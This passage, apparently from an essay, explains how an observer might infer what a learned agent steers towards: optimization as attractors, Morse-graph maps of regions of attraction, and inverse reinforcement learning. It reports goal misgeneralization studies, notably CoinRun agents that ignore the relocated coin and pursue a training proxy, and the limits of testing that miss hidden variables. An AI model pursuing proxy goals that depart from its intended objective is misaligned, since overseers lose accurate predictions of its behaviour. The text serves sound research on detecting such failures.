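Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody has models or measurements accurate enough for the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but reply that the model can be cautious and include every outcome that can't be ruled out. This works for a file system with six tools, but under a model that cautious, an agent with open access to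 the internet might be permitted to do almost nothing.

Another objection, which Abate notes, is that finite abstractions of complex systems tend to become too large or too slow to compute. He recommends certificates instead because they apply directly to the original system. However, learned certificates also have to be verified, and Marzari and colleagues add that they bring modelling assumptions of their own. Certifying the interface avoids analysing the language model but gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the agent will probably not cause the listed harms, whether or not it does its job.

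## Inferring what a learned agent steers towards

An observer who did not know the drug pump's target could find it by watching where the concentration settles. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) builds a general definition on this idea. An optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, even when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a crew building a house from a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the crew puts them back. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push moves it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back.

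Flint points out that dynamical systems theory already calls the target set an attractor. The larger set is its region of attraction. His definition treats the agent and its surroundings as one system, as in the closed loop, and doesn't mention intentions.

The definition would be trivial without the large starting set and the recovery from disturbances. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, notes that somebody could claim of any trajectory that the system was optimizing for its exact outcome. Disturbing the system tests that claim. For example, moving one billiard ball while the balls are rolling would change the arrangement in which they come to rest, so the original arrangement was not a target. Dovetail adds that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

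### A procedure for finding targets

The definition suggests four steps:

1. Close the loop by fixing the policy and counting its memory and surroundings as part of the state.
2. Find the attractors without assuming where they are or how many there are.
3. Estimate the region of attraction of each one.
4. Disturb the system in many different ways and record which disturbances it corrects.

Running the earlier example backwards in time gives x' = x − x³, which has two targets. The equilibria are still −1, 0 and 1, but now 0 is unstable and the other two are stable. Every positive state converges to 1 and every negative state to −1. The function

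V = (x² − 1)²/4, V' = −(x − x³)²

shows both targets at once, because it is zero at ±1 and decreases everywhere except at the three equilibria. It is not quite a Lyapunov function, since it has two zeros and V' also vanishes at 0. On either side of 0, however, it is a Lyapunov function for the target on that side.

Disturbing the state shows how stable each target is. If a push moves the state from 1 to 0.1, the state gets back to 0.9 in about three time units, but a push past 0 sends it to −1. A persistent push, such as adding a constant −0.3 to the rate, moves the resting state from 1 to about 0.79. A constant below about −0.385 removes the positive target, so the state crosses to the negative side.

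### Drawing a map of where states go

The simplest way to find attractors is to simulate from random starting states. By the earlier calculation, if a region of attraction fills 1% of the sampled space, 300 starts have a 95% chance of including at least one inside it. But each simulation has to run until the state settles, and its endpoint is weak evidence of where nearby starting states end up.

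A Morse graph makes better use of short simulations. It divides the state space into cells and records which cells a state can reach from each one in a fixed time. For x' = x − x³, three cells and one time unit are enough:

| Cell | Where its states are one time unit later | Cells it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| [−1.5, −0.5] | [−1.04, −0.84] | itself |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.84, 0.84] | all three |
| [0.5, 1.5] | [0.84, 1.04] | itself |

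States in each outer cell never leave it, so each outer cell contains an attractor. This reveals two targets without anyone having to specify the number in advance. States in the middle cell can end up on either side. Splitting that cell at ±0.25 leaves only [−0.25, 0.25] undecided, and further splitting narrows that interval.

In larger problems, several cells may form a loop, and the program merges them into one node. Nodes that lead to no other node contain the attractors. Because a cell has infinitely many states, the program simulates only from its corners and widens each result by a margin based on a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is large enough, the graph includes every possible transition.

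On a pendulum controlled by LQR, this method estimated the region of attraction with 97% accuracy from 120,000 simulation steps. A neural Lyapunov method reached 98% but needed 667 million steps. This method is hard to scale to many dimensions, since ten cells per axis would make 10⁶⁷ cells for a robot with 67 state variables.

*MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023), which reports the pendulum comparison, therefore compresses the state first. It trains an encoder that turns the state into two numbers, a decoder that reconstructs the state from them, and a third network that predicts how the two numbers change. It then draws the Morse graph in this two-dimensional latent space. The method needs recorded trajectories but no equations for the robot or its controller.

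Compression can merge targets. If an encoder kept only y = x², the system with two targets would become y' = 2y(1 − y), which has a single attractor at y = 1. Training the decoder guards against this, because no decoder can recover the sign of x from x². Still, any guarantee from the graph applies to the learned latent dynamics, not the robot. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can include states from which the robot fails.

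### How accurate the maps are

Vieira and colleagues tested whether the method could tell which starting states lead to success. In the table, precision is the share of starts the method placed in the desired region that succeeded, recall is the share of successful starts it placed there, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column shows the F-score for always predicting success. It follows from the controllers' success rates, which were 15–35% for the first two systems and 80–90% for the others.

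| System | State variables | Trajectories | Precision | Recall | F-score | Always predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 94% | 85% | 89% | 26–52% |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 1,440 | 86% | 77% | 81% | 26–52% |
| Humanoid getting up | 67 | 1,000 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89–95% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 3,072 | 90% | 97% | 93% | 89–95% |

The method clearly works on the first two systems. The figures for the humanoid and the hand are weaker evidence, because predicting success every time would score about as well. With three latent dimensions instead of two, the method did predict success every time for the humanoid, placing every valid state in the desired region, and its F-score rose to 94%. The 89% precision in that run must therefore be the controller's success rate. If the test set was the same, the two-dimensional version placed about three-quarters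 of the failing starts, the starts an observer most needs to identify, in the desired region.

Weaker controllers, which succeeded from 50–65% of states, make a better test. Always predicting success would give an F-score of 67–79% for these controllers. The F-score was 86% for a humanoid with limited speed, which is above that range, but 78% for a hand that had to lift the cube, which is within it.

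The experiments also relied on more information than the second step of the procedure allows. Vieira and colleagues restarted every run that found fewer than two attractors and used the outcomes of recorded trajectories to identify the desired one. The recordings must also include trajectories that start near the boundary between success and failure, or the method may find only one attractor.

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the state with video. It reduces each image to a black-and-white outline and encodes several frames together, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. With three latent dimensions, precision was between 97% and 100% on all five tasks, while recall was between 47% and 73%, so this version rarely mistakes a failure for a success but misses many successful starts. It is also sensitive to image noise, which lowered the F-score for the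 humanoid from 84% to 30%. For the pendulum, the two-dimensional map showed several attractors and the three-dimensional one showed two, so the number of targets depended on how many latent dimensions the observer chose. The training loss also pushes successes and failures apart, which favours a map with two groups.

### Inferring costs from demonstrations

Morse graphs locate targets but do not show how an agent ranks the other states. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover that ranking by finding a cost function that the agent's behaviour minimises. Standard methods start with a candidate cost function, compute the best policy for it, compare that policy with the agent's observed behaviour and revise the cost function. This process takes a lot of computation.

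In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021) search over control Lyapunov functions instead. They rely on inverse optimality, the result that every control Lyapunov function is the value function for some cost that is positive away from the target. In *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues (2024) extend the method to continuous time.

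Suppose the dynamics are x' = f(x) + g(x)u and effort costs uᵀRu. The best input then pushes the state down the slope of the value function, in proportion to −R⁻¹gᵀ∇V, so each observed movement carries information about ∇V. Tesfazgi and colleagues write V as a polynomial and model the agent's policy as

u = −λ(x) R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇V(x),

where λ is a positive scaling function. They use sum-of-squares programming to fit V to the demonstrations while keeping its slope nonzero away from the target. They then fit λ, making it large enough for V to decrease everywhere.

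Because λ can compensate for any error in the steepness of V, the data determine only the direction of V's slope, and therefore the shape of its level sets. The method can learn which states the agent treats as equally bad, but not how much worse one level is than another.

In a test with two state variables and a known value function, the demonstrations were short movements starting from points on a grid. With 49 movements from one quarter of the state space, the learned level sets matched the true ones only in that quarter. With a grid over the whole space, they matched almost everywhere. The learned policy reached the target from every state even with the smaller grid, but that is not evidence about the demonstrator. The method assumes that the agent converges to a single known target.

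Tesfazgi and colleagues also fitted 30 handwritten shapes, with seven demonstrations of each. Another method, AIRL, which doesn't guarantee stability, ended at the wrong point on two of the four shapes they show and was unstable on a third. AIRL's mean squared error over all 30 shapes was about an eighth of theirs, but their curves were closer on two measures of shape. The handwriting data didn't include dynamics, so Tesfazgi and colleagues had to invent equations for the pen's motion. The people who drew the shapes weren't moving a pen governed by those equations, so the recovered function cannot show what they were minimising.

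### One target, many rankings

Knowing the target and all the trajectories does not determine how the agent ranks states. For x' = −x, y' = −y, both x² + 4y² and 4x² + y² are Lyapunov functions. The first assigns 1 to the state (1, 0) and 4 to (0, 1), and the second does the reverse. If lower values meant preferred states, the agent would prefer (1, 0) under the first function and (0, 1) under the second, even though its behaviour is the same.

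One might hope to reject one of them because it doesn't correspond to a sensible cost. But both do. Along any trajectory,

V(start) − V(state at time T) = ∫₀^T (−V') dt.

As T grows, the second term on the left tends to zero, so V at the start equals the integral of −V' over all future time. Any smooth Lyapunov function is therefore the policy's cost-to-go for the running cost −V'. Here the running costs are 2x² + 8y² and 8x² + 2y², both of which are zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

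Assuming that the agent is optimal doesn't help either. Suppose it controls both velocities, x' = u₁ and y' = u₂, and minimises the total of

a(x² + u₁²) + b(y² + u₂²).

For every positive a and b, the best policy is u₁ = −x, u₂ = −y, and the value function is ax² + by². The method of Tesfazgi and colleagues returns a single answer only because R must be fixed beforehand. If R weights effort in y four times as heavily as effort in x, the answer has the shape of x² + 4y². If the weights are swapped, it has the shape of 4x² + y².

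All these functions have the same target and region of attraction, as do the solutions of Zubov's equation for different choices of Ψ. They also order states along a trajectory in the same way, so (0.5, 0) ranks above (1, 0) in every one. They can differ in how they order states on different trajectories.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished in 2016. Some changes to a reward, such as doubling it, never affect what an agent prefers. Others don't affect the behaviour observed so far but would affect behaviour in another situation. The two functions above differ in the second way, so a new situation could distinguish them.

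### What effort and choices can add

Measuring effort is one way to narrow the possibilities. If an observer knows that the agent's objective penalizes a push equally in either direction, then a = b in the example, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank equally. The observer needs to know how heavily the objective penalizes effort, as well as how much effort the agent makes, because every agent in that family makes exactly the same movements.

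Effort also matters because an agent that is penalised for it may settle away from the state its objective otherwise favours. Suppose x' = −x + u, and the agent minimises the long-run average of (x − 1)² + ru². Holding the state at x takes a constant input u = x, so the agent settles at x = 1/(1 + r). With r = 1 this is 0.5, although the state term (x − 1)² is smallest at x = 1. Reducing r to 0.25 moves the attractor to 0.8. An observer who can vary r can therefore work out where the agent would settle if effort carried no penalty.

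Another way is to make the agent choose between states. Suppose an agent at (1, 1) has only enough fuel to correct one coordinate. If it corrects x and ends at (0, 1), it ranks that state above (1, 0), which rules out x² + 4y² as the function it minimises. Further choices can measure the ratio of the weights on x² and y². An agent that minimises 4x² + y² would be indifferent between (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), because the function equals 1 at both.

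Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, collected choices like these from trained agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They then ran each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

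To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the agents ranked the objects fairly consistently, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

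These rankings describe what the policy does when it faces a choice, but not necessarily what it was minimising before then. A network that has never run short of fuel may respond to a shortage in a way unrelated to its earlier behaviour.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl passes every step of the procedure, yet few people would say it has a goal. Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system. Dovetail also counts attractors as optimizers but considers agents the more interesting kind.

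The fourth step can distinguish the ball from an agent moving a ball. If somebody puts a barrier in the way, the ball stops, while a capable robot lifts it over. A constant push gives a similar test. The system x' = −x + d settles at d, so the push moves its resting state. A controller that keeps a running total z of past errors gives

x' = −x − z + d, z' = x,

which settles at x = 0 whatever the value of d. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome.

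He also considers how easily a system can acquire a new target. Changing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point, but no comparably small change would do that to a ball rolling by itself. This test requires access to the agent's internals. A bottle cap, which some definitions would count as an optimizer, fails both of Flint's requirements. It keeps water in the bottle, so the set of states with the water inside is forward invariant, but it does nothing to bring spilled water back.

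### Agents that never settle at their goal

The procedure can also miss an agent's objective entirely. The discounted agent discussed earlier has a cost that is lowest at 0, yet its optimal policy moves the state away from 0 at every step. If walls at ±10 stopped the state and the policy stayed the same, the observer would find attractors at the walls, where the state cost is highest.

An agent that tries to grow without limit has no target state to find. Flint counts a person working to make money as an example of optimization, although the target is a high bank balance with no upper bound and there is no fixed point. In the simplest model, x' = x, wealth grows exponentially. The function 1/x decreases along every trajectory from a positive start but never reaches zero.

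Observing an agent for a limited time can't show that its growth has no limit. Starting from x = 1, an agent with x' = x reaches 148.41 after five time units, while one with x' = x(1 − x/10⁶), which settles at a million, reaches 148.39. An observer who stops there cannot tell whether an agent is steering towards a million or will grow without limit. MORALS may also impose a target, because it confines its latent space to a box, and endless growth could look like an attractor at the edge.

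Tracking a different variable sometimes helps. If a fund always returns to 5% annual growth after a setback, then 5% is an attractor for its growth rate. We can use this to predict how fast the fund will grow, but not whether it will stop growing.

### When the trained goal and a proxy coincide

In the best-known experiment on mistaken goals, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to new conditions but it pursues the wrong goal.

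An observer who tested the agent only on the training levels would have found one target, the end of the level, where the coin was. The coin's position is part of the state, but it never varied in those levels, so disturbing the player's position could not have shown whether the agent was steering towards the coin or towards the end of the level.

Further tests ruled out the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it continued to the right in all 114 cases. The critic, however, gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. So the value function, which an earlier section considered as a candidate Lyapunov function, indicated a target that the policy was not steering towards.

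Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Later work has tried other remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin without any reward information from the changed levels. But ACE kept learning in those levels, while the agents of Langosco and colleagues usually had not seen them before the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that a proxy survives when training rarely includes situations where pursuing it differs from pursuing the true goal. It proposes choosing training situations with high regret, where the policy earns much less than the best possible policy would.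 An observer can choose tests similarly, by looking for conditions in which two plausible targets would lead the agent to different places.

Brown and Young found that an agent's last training goal can also be a poor guide to what it steers towards. After a second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

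There is also no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

### Prediction without knowing the motive

Defenders of the attractor view can accept all these cases and reply that people mainly need to know where a system will end up. If a drug pump brings the concentration to 10 milligrams per litre from every starting level, the patient is in danger whatever the software represents internally. The region of attraction also shows which interventions the system will undo. Flint sets the question of intention aside for a similar reason, noting that a tree has no central mind but still grows back after someone cuts off a branch.

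On this view, CoinRun supports the procedure. The correct prediction for the new levels was that the agent runs to the end of the level, and anyone who had moved the coin would have discovered this. The mistake was to describe the agent's target in terms of the reward used in training.

Critics reply that the observer has to know which variables to change. Suppose the closed loop is x' = s − x, where s is 0 in every test. In those tests, the state returns to 0 from every starting point and after every push. If s becomes 1 in use, the same system converges to 1. In CoinRun, s was the coin's position. For a language-model agent, it could be almost anything in the transcript, such as the record left by a weaker agent in the goal-drift experiments.

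A defender can add s to the state and repeat the analysis, but only after someone has thought of s. This is the strongest reason to care about what an agent represents, since knowing how it identifies its target could help predict its behaviour in untested conditions. Training history may also help. Brown and Young built a model with a few hidden variables that predicts an agent's choices from the sequence of goals it was trained on, and they report that the model also works for kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to. Their agents acted in small mazes, with goals that differed only in colour and shape.

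More tests of the same kind would not answer the critics. The earlier confidence bound covers only trials drawn the same way, so if s was 0 in all of them, the bound does not apply when s is 1.
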